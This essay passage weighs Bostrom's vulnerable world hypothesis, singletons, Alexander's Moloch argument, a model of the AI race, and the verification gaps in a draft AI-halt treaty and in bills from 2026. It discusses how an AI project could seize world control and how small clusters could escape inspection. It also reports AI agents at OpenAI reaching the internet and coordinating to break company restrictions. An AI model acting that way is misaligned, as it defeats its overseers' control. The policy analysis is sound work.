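Bostrom also lists reasons against mass surveillance and world government. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know they are being recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would remain to show a better way was possible. Bostrom writes, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." As a first step, he suggests narrower measures, such as background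 checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

In terms of the five premises, Bostrom argues that surveillance and global governance could have a high r against many dangers. He doesn't claim that the benefit exceeds the expected harm, q × t + c.

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of research on existential risk, wrote that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". Defenders called this misleading because it leaves out his qualifications, and quoted his statement that such systems "could also have bad consequences". Critics replied that Bostrom's intentions matter less than how readers will take the paper. He published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and ended it by telling influential readers that fundamental changes in policing and governance "may be the only way"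 to gain general protection. He also made turnkey totalitarianism a centrepiece of public interviews.

Bostrom had answered the charge before the journal published the paper in November 2019. An earlier version was public in April, when The Next Web (2019) discussed it, and he presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance. But he told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said his point was that a general capacity to survive black balls would require it. Cherwell also quotes him as acknowledging "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

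A similar dispute followed Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. Tabarrok quoted the passage about states that refuse to watch their citizens as if it applied to any black ball. A commenter replied that Bostrom is "frequently misread", and that the passage concerns only a biological technology that one malicious person could use to kill billions. The commenter is right about the passage, but Bostrom says elsewhere that a general ability to stabilize civilization would require far stronger policing and far stronger global governance.

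So Cremer and Kemp's summary misstates Bostrom's conclusion. Their worry about readers is more reasonable. Bostrom says he will write "almost nothing" about the potential downsides because people already know them, and he adds only one paragraph and a discussion of totalitarianism. A policymaker could easily remember the necklace and forget the qualification. That is a good reason to have written the paper differently, but it doesn't show that believing in extinction risk commits anyone to surveillance.

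### How many people would do it

Almost nobody wants to destroy civilization. Terrorists usually have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them or deter them. People who want destruction for its own sake are few and often incompetent. Some terrible things already seem possible, but nobody has done them.

This is a good reason to doubt that civilization would fall to a technology that requires skill, money and teamwork. It is much weaker if an ordinary person could use the technology alone. Bostrom's one in a million is a guess, but even if it is a hundred times too high, there would still be 80 such people. He also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Mass destruction was difficult throughout the period the reassuring record covers, so the record is weak evidence about what would happen if it became easy.

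### Whether freedom protects people better

Tabarrok argues that political liberty and fast technological progress can reduce the danger. Most threats have several possible antidotes. Better vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger immune systems, for example, could all help against an engineered disease. If many people are free to pursue different ideas, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the threat or alongside it. Faster progress also shortens any period in which a dangerous technology exists without an antidote.

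A small example shows how much speed might help. Suppose an urn contains 100 inventions in random order, including one danger and one antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come in the same draw. Counting that as safe raises the chance of safety from 50% to about 55%. The number of antidotes matters more. With three, the chance that at least one comes before the danger is 75%, even if people draw one at a time.

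Tabarrok's case is therefore strongest where defences are plentiful and quick to deploy. But a new vaccine must be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone, and Bostrom notes that there may be no adequate defence against nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defences against AI misuse, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

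His argument against a world surveillance state is more persuasive. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, often of their own people. To stay in power, a world state would want powerful weapons and an AI that monitored everyone, so it would be developing some of the technologies it was supposed to control. And its citizens could not move to another country if it began to abuse them. These are reasons to think that q, the chance of a separate disaster in the formula, is high, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

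Tabarrok accepts that modest international oversight of a few especially dangerous technologies might be worthwhile. Bostrom recommends similar oversight as a first step, so they disagree mainly about how much further to go.

### Whether anyone can test the hypothesis

No number of harmless inventions can refute the hypothesis, because the next one might be the black ball. If humanity had already drawn a black ball that killed everybody, nobody would be here to record it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science, though he doesn't conclude that the hypothesis is untestable. He thinks that before researchers draw from the urn, they should map which technologies lead to which others and where the dangerous ones lie.

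Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. An owner who knows nothing about engines might think the repair hopeless, or demand that the manufacturer monitor every part. A good mechanic knows how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail. The scientists who checked whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere did something similar and got a useful answer, though the surprise of 1954 shows that such checks can also go wrong.

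The research that would best test the vulnerable world hypothesis might itself cause a disaster. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods that would be almost impossible to govern. He admits that he is tempted, as a scientist, to prove that they exist, but he thinks scientists should resist, because knowing that something is possible can be most of what someone needs to do it.

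Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that, even without much stronger policing and governance, humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. He thinks many disputes about existential risk come from disagreement about which kind of world we live in. For most of his life he believed in a friendly world and in open, aggressive research. He now doubts that such research should continue forever, but he wants any replacement to preserve most of the benefits of a liberal society. Neither hypothesis can be ruled out, so the case for permanent surveillance depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

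### Whether surveillance would create its own enemies

Ćirković also warns that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to tyranny, tyranny radicalises people, and the growing threat leads to more surveillance. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's analysis and recommends resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising its victims.

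His evidence is mostly the novel and general scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and he doesn't estimate how many people a surveillance state would radicalise. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the added risk might also be small. If halving the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation removes only 5–10% of the risk from easy mass destruction, doubling it should add a similarly small amount. But the added risk would be larger if surveillance radicalised the engineers and officials who run the system, since they would know how to evade it.

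### Which type of danger AI is

Bostrom mentions one way that AI could fit into his typology, through a race to build superintelligence. He imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom writes in a note that the leading developer of superintelligence could be in a similar position. It would have to launch its AI before it was safe, or lose its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

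This race dynamic belongs with the arms race in Bostrom's Type 2a. Restraining it means changing the incentives of the leaders of a few companies and states. Making eight billion people wear cameras would do almost nothing to change those incentives.

AI could also cause disaster in other ways. Even without rivals, developers might all wrongly believe a system was safe and launch it, which would be the hidden danger of Type 0. Better testing would help prevent this, but surveillance of the public would not. Or an AI might help a terrorist make a weapon, which could be the easy destruction of Type 1. The argument for surveillance is stronger in that case, although a company could also refuse to release the AI, or governments could control the materials the weapon requires.

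For superintelligence, how many people would have to be watched depends on what it takes to build one. If it takes a vast data centre, inspectors can concentrate on the few organisations that own one, and everyone else can keep their privacy. If anyone could build it at home, the case for watching everyone would return, and the problem would be worse than with the easy atomic bomb. The danger from the bomb comes from the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass death or at least don't mind it. A much larger number of people, who only want money or fame, could also build a superintelligence that kills everyone because they are wrong about whether it is safe.

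In an intermediate case, training an AI requires a data centre but running a copy does not. If a developer publishes the model, watching data centres will no longer control who can use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a future in which advanced AI spreads to many actors, including terrorists, and leaves open under what conditions surveillance could prevent harm. Preventing publication would be far less intrusive than watching everyone who might download a copy. Even if a dangerous AI could run on a home computer, governments might monitor computers rather than everything people do at home. That would still be a serious intrusion, since people keep much of their private lives on their computers.

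The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, so many people may later be able to build an AI that only a few companies can build today. A halt of a few years, while dangerous systems still need large data centres, would not require mass surveillance. A permanent ban might eventually require it, unless someone first found a way to make superintelligence safe or to defend against it.

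## Whether only a single world power can end the race: Superintelligence and Meditations on Moloch

Watching the public would do little to stop a race among a few companies and states. Two texts discuss whether a single world power could end such a race, and whether anything less would be enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how one AI project might come to control the world. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) draws on Bostrom's book and concludes that humanity should want a benevolent superintelligence to rule everything.

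### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Neither text recommends a worldwide halt, partly because of doubt that anyone can stop a technology for good. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. He had proposed it by 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*.

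The conjecture doesn't imply that a halt would be futile, because it sets no date and so is compatible with a halt of fifty years. It is unproven, but if it is true, somebody would eventually build the AI despite a permanent ban, as long as the rest of science carried on.

Cremer and Kemp complain that Bostrom and like-minded writers assume, without showing, that technological progress is inevitable, and neglect the forces that drive people to build dangerous technologies. They also ask why slowing some technologies and speeding up others should be more feasible than a moratorium. One answer is that a slowdown still gains time if a few developers cheat, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if one developer succeeds, though this is a reason to doubt only permanent bans, not temporary ones.

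Bostrom is also suspicious of claims that restraint is futile. Scientists who oppose a funding cut often say that other countries will do the research anyway. He notes that they almost never say this when a government offers them more money, though the argument would apply equally well there.

He concludes from the conjecture mainly that the order of inventions matters, so he favours differential technological development, which doesn't always mean delaying AI. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from other inventions. Suppose that superintelligence built now has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that another coming technology has a 10% chance unless a superintelligence prevents it. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%. If it comes second, humanity has to survive both, and the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence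 to below about 22%.

### How a lead could turn into control of the world

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. It could be a tyranny or a dominant AI, but also a democracy or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. By definition, it can solve all major global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone.

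The race itself might produce a singleton. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the nine-month mark. It could disable its rivals and make its lead permanent.

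A lead of six months is plausible. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, including the atomic bomb and satellites, and found that the leader was between one month and five years ahead of the runner-up. But if going from human level to superintelligence took decades, several projects would probably be doing it at the same time, and none might get far enough ahead to rule the world.

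A project with such a lead might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom mentions several restraints on people in this position. A state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then turn on the other twenty-five, and so on. An AI that acts as a single agent would not have to fear such a betrayal, and it might be willing to take a gamble that a state would refuse.

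### Which drastic measures Bostrom endorses

Bostrom discusses many drastic measures, mostly as predictions. He expects that if governments thought superintelligence was close, they would try to nationalise projects on their own territory. A powerful state might obtain foreign projects through theft, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy those it couldn't obtain. Governments might also outlaw civilian research.

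He thinks keeping track of the leading project would be much easier than preventing all AI research, which requires only a personal computer and sometimes only pen and paper. Authorities could identify most of the capable researchers from their publications, degrees and contacts, and reliable lie detectors would make secret projects easier to uncover. Now that training the most capable models requires large data centres, inspectors have more to look for than he supposed in 2014.

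Bostrom's historical example of forcible control is the American nuclear monopoly. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, advocated launching or threatening a nuclear strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Bostrom says the idea now seems "borderline silly or morally obscene". He thinks better of the Baruch plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international agency whose sanctions no great power could veto. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted.

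Bostrom himself prefers collaboration. Developers who work together have less reason to hurry, can spend more on safety, and are less likely to fight. They can also share what they learn about controlling AI, and more people are likely to benefit from the result. He proposes that developers build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Countries could start a joint project even if they couldn't monitor everyone, since a well-funded project would probably beat rivals that had to stay small to avoid detection. But each country might fear that its partners would use what they learned in a secret project of their own.

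Bostrom comes closest to endorsing a takeover when he imagines a country so far ahead that it could use extremely effective propaganda to persuade most people elsewhere to disarm. If the country meant to benefit everyone, for instance by creating a fair and representative world government, he finds it unclear whether there would even be a cogent moral objection. An obvious objection seems to be that people whom a superior intelligence has talked into disarming have not consented in the usual sense, and would have no remedy if the country's intentions changed. Bostrom adds that whether a singleton is desirable depends on what kind it is and what the alternatives are.

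### A mathematical model of the race

A developer may hurry merely because it believes that it has a rival. The Allies rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how this kind of pressure affects safety. They make these assumptions:

- There are n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ.
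- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

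A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by d, so it loses d/n. The gain and loss are equal when

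s = μ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

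Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. One exception is when teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 4. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. This result doesn't count against verification, because inspectors would check whether teams were keeping an agreement, and the model includes information only about capability and contains no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

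They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. None of these requires a world ruler. With two ignorant teams, reducing the enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, a single ruler could end the race and still build a superintelligence that kills everyone. The model also doesn't let teams choose to build nothing, so we can't learn from it whether they would agree to a halt.

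### The fish farms

Alexander calls competition of every kind, from arms races to cancer, Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch is his answer to what keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His clearest example comes from an older text he reposted as Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), noting that it no longer completely reflected his views.

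A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farmers install one, and each earns $700 a month.

A farmer called Steve switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They notice and begin to copy him. By the time four hundred filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone was filtering, and the farmers who still use filters earn $300. Steve proposes a pact, and everyone signs except Mike. Mike then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact falls apart.

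No farmer can stop this alone. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, so he comes out $299 ahead whatever the others do. The other farms lose $999 between them. Once every farmer does the same, they all earn nothing. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't use a filter.

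### From the King of the Lake to the Gardener

The King of the Lake is an ordinary government, and Alexander accepts that governments solve many such problems. He says schools, guilds, religions and friendships can too, because they also have rules and ways to punish people who break them. But governments compete with each other, and politicians compete for office. If one country bans a dangerous technology, others can use it to get ahead.

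Scott Alexander thinks competition has not yet ruined everything because there are spare resources, bodies have physical limits, companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all these restraints. For example, companies that can replace workers with robots no longer have to offer working conditions that people will accept. Bostrom describes a similar future in which people can copy digital workers so cheaply that wages fall to the cost of running them.

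Alexander considers authoritarian rule as a remedy, since a monarch who has permanently won every competition could in theory impose whatever is best for everyone. He objects that the monarch may turn out to be a Stalin, and that foreign competitors will eventually overwhelm even a well-run country. Actual monarchs also face competition from the generals and officials they need, who might overthrow them.

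Alexander expects the first superintelligence to improve itself so quickly that it could permanently suppress all competition, without needing generals. If it shared human values, it could protect art, love and philosophy from being sacrificed for competitive advantage. His answer to Moloch is therefore to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

Bostrom's surveillance scheme is meant to stop people who want mass destruction, whereas Alexander's Gardener is meant to stop competition from forcing decent people to do things they hate. Alexander does not ask for cameras around people's necks or a human police force, and people might be freer under the Gardener than they are now. He also does not want to halt AI development, because he thinks stopping it in one country would merely leave others to build the ruler of the universe.

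But the Gardener would have far more power than any police state. Officials in a police state can refuse orders, neighbouring countries can take in refugees, and dictators die. The Gardener wouldn't depend on officials or have neighbours, and it need never die, so people would have no protection from it if it weren't benevolent.

### Whether competition needs a single ruler

The dangers of competition don't imply that one power must rule the world. The lake needs a rule requiring filters and somebody to enforce it, but the king doesn't need to control the price of fish. The farmers could also afford enforcement. Each earns $700 more with filters than after the collapse, so if inspectors cost each farm $10, each farmer would still be $690 better off.

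Bostrom's definition of a singleton makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. If any arrangement, including a set of well-enforced norms, counts as a singleton when it can solve all major global coordination problems, then it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can solve them all. But the AI race is only one of those problems, and a treaty that limited large training runs and left trade, taxes and borders alone might end it without creating a world government.

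People sometimes manage shared resources without a ruler. Alexander says fishermen don't keep voluntary pacts in practice, and cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected cases of fishermen who kept such pacts. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen used to fight over the best places to fish. Their cooperative listed the places, drew lots for them each September, and had every boat move to the next place each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and cheating was easy to detect because the fisherman whose turn it was would find somebody else there.

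Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that the users can help to change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and increase. An agreement on frontier AI could have some of these features, since there are few developers and their data centres are hard to hide. But the Alanya fishermen lived near each other, had the support of a state, and could survive being cheated for a day. No state has authority over the United States and China, and penalties that start small would not help if the first offence were to create an uncontrollable superintelligence. The penalties would therefore have to apply to early preparations.

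Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is more optimistic, arguing that cooperation can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That wouldn't be enough by itself on the lake. A farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count the benefit of his filter as about $51, well below its $300 cost. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to seem worthwhile. But slightly unselfish farmers might also shun Steve or help pay for inspectors, which costs them much less than running a filter out of kindness.

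The AI race also differs from the lake because Steve profits from switching off his filter, while a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control dies along with everyone else. Suppose two countries both think superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Each rates extinction at 0, its own safe superintelligence at 1, a rival's at 0.5, and the world without superintelligence at 0.6. If both hold off, each gets 0.6. If only one builds, it can expect 0.5 and the other 0.25. If both race with equal chances of winning, each can expect 0.375.

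Each country would rather hold off if the other does, and race if the other races, so they need good evidence about each other more than they need a ruler. If both thought the risk was only 20%, building alone would be worth 0.8, and each would be tempted to cheat even if it could trust the other. So a high risk estimate can make a voluntary halt easier if both countries share it. A country that disagreed would still have to be persuaded or pressured, and so might a company that cared less about what it stood to lose. Some of the pressure might have to be severe, but one reluctant country is a much smaller problem than everyone wanting to cheat.

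### What if the single power has bad aims?

Bostrom argues that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't be kind just because it was clever. Alexander agrees, and warns that a superintelligence with a random goal would destroy everything people value. Building the Gardener therefore requires solving the same problem that makes superintelligence dangerous. Someone who thinks a superintelligence built today would have a 90% chance of killing everyone can expect an attempt to build the Gardener today to have at most a 10% chance of success. For that person, Alexander's plan is a reason to do safety research first, and possibly to support a halt while it is done.

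A superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly might not be the Gardener either, because it could serve one company or one dictator. Even makers with good intentions would have to decide whose values it should optimise for, and people disagree about religion, animals, the family, and how much equality to want. If the makers got this wrong and the Gardener could prevent all challenges to its rule, the result would be lock-in, meaning nobody could correct the mistake later.

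A singleton made up of enforceable norms would carry less of this risk if several states had to approve any use of force and could amend the norms. But these features would also make it slower to act and easier to block, as Stalin's rejection of the Baruch plan shows.

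## What enforcing a halt to AI research would take

A treaty on AI could leave trade, taxes and borders alone, but someone would still have to enforce it. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2023 that sustaining an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would probably take a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, warned that enforcing such a ban would take a global government, and that this would make permanent tyranny much more likely.

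Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that a ban on developing cutting-edge AI would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. Governments already forbid other dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons. Developing a cutting-edge AI takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can stop it if they act now, without intruding on the average person any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. They concede that in ten years a laptop might be enough if people keep improving chips and algorithms.

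Barnett gave two reasons for his conclusion. First, countries would be tempted to break the pause. One that did might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward. Second, AI gets cheaper to train. From an estimate of how much calculation a human brain does, Barnett inferred that people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. At that price, watching a few data centres won't stop everybody who wants to try. Barnett didn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but he thought the evidence for a coming catastrophe was too weak.

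The comparison with tax havens works only if AI is cheap to build. A tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks, whereas a country that wants to build a frontier AI today needs chips that very few companies can make. Both sides expect a ban to become more intrusive as the compute needed to build AI falls, but they disagree about whether governments can prevent that fall.

### Whom the draft treaty would watch

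The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would organise inspections. The halt might last for decades.

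The draft sets these limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model. This is lower than it may sound, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its V3 model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. They must hand over their code, let inspectors examine their data, and use only methods from an approved list.
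- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission and don't have to report anything.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The rules on chips measure computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would retain ownership of their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They would need permission to transfer chips, and even broken ones would stay on the register until somebody certified their destruction.

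| Part of the draft | Who would be watched | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors approve the run in advance and can stop it |
| Chip registration | Owners of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | A register with serial numbers where available, updated every 90 days |
| Chip production | Chipmakers and their main suppliers | Tracking of every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre |
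| Chip use | Operators of declared data centres | Continuous monitoring by inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic |
| Research limits | AI researchers, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people | Interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations |

Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites if there was credible evidence of cheating. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The executive council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum under the draft.

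Each government would set its own penalties for people who break the rules, but these would have to be severe enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues cite prison terms for leaking atomic secrets as a precedent. In a footnote, they suggest governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A country that cheats could face sanctions, lose its AI hardware or, as a last resort, suffer a military attack on its data centres.

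The halt would have no fixed end date. Suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously. Barnett thinks a temporary pause would tend to become permanent because nobody may ever be able to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. He points out that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

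Some countries might also leave before the halt ended. To make this less dangerous, the executive council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that a country couldn't build up a stockpile, withdraw and quickly train a superintelligence.

For the general public, this treaty would be much closer to nuclear safeguards than to Bostrom's panopticon. Most people would never meet an inspector, and nobody would have to wear a camera. But officials from a rival power could question AI researchers about their work, and the researchers' own government would keep track of who employed them. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and multilateral control.

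### What inspectors can check now

How well the treaty would work depends largely on how small a data centre inspectors can find. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

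This leaves a gap, because small clusters can do a lot of training if nobody interrupts them. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. A hundred would take about four months, and a thousand 12 days. At 2025 prices, a hundred H100s cost about $3 million. A rich criminal could therefore break the limit with a cluster that inspectors might not find. But 10^24 FLOP is meant to be well below the danger level, so one such run needn't be a disaster as long as algorithms don't improve much.

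New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables can make a data centre useless for large training runs while customers can still use existing models. Inspectors can also measure power consumption, or repeat a declared calculation and compare the results.

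Reliable remote monitoring doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use even if a skilled government tried to tamper with them. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Until reliable monitoring exists, a government that doesn't trust its rivals would have to station inspectors in their data centres or insist that the chips stay switched off.

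It is harder still to check that a finished model isn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. AI has improved since then. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned in July 2026 that more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. A halt that began now would leave more capable models running than one that began in 2025. Inspectors might therefore have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would affect far more people.

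Finally, neither satellites nor chip registers would reveal a few researchers using ordinary computers to work on a completely different kind of AI. The draft relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch them. Its optimistic assessment of verification comes from people who want the treaty, and no group of countries has tried to run such a system, so it would be sensible to test the inspections on a small scale first.

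### The bills of 2026

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would each ban superintelligence in one country and seek a ban everywhere else. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would require developers to take precautions against making their models materially better at certain skills, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money, but it sets no limit in FLOP. It would also make it a crime to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without human approval at each major stage.

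The act would affect customers of large computing companies, which would have to record who rents their AI chips, how much each customer uses and, as far as the company knows, what for. The companies would also have to report suspected crimes under the act. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, but could not enter private homes. The government could use the information it collected only to enforce the act.

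Under the ban, a person who tried to build a superintelligence, or recklessly risked building one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Emergency orders would lapse after six months unless the government gave Parliament its reasons for renewing them, but the ban would have no expiry date.

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules.

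The exact wording of a ban could matter a great deal. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the forbidden systems as ones that exceed human ability. If systems that only match human ability are also banned, regulators might have to decide whether some existing models are already illegal.

The American department would mostly watch companies. They would need authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The prison terms of up to 20 years would apply to some company decision-makers and to people who recklessly break the law without acting for a company.

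Sanders had already proposed a simpler measure in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would need very little surveillance, since a building site is hard to hide. But it wouldn't stop anyone from training more capable models in existing data centres.

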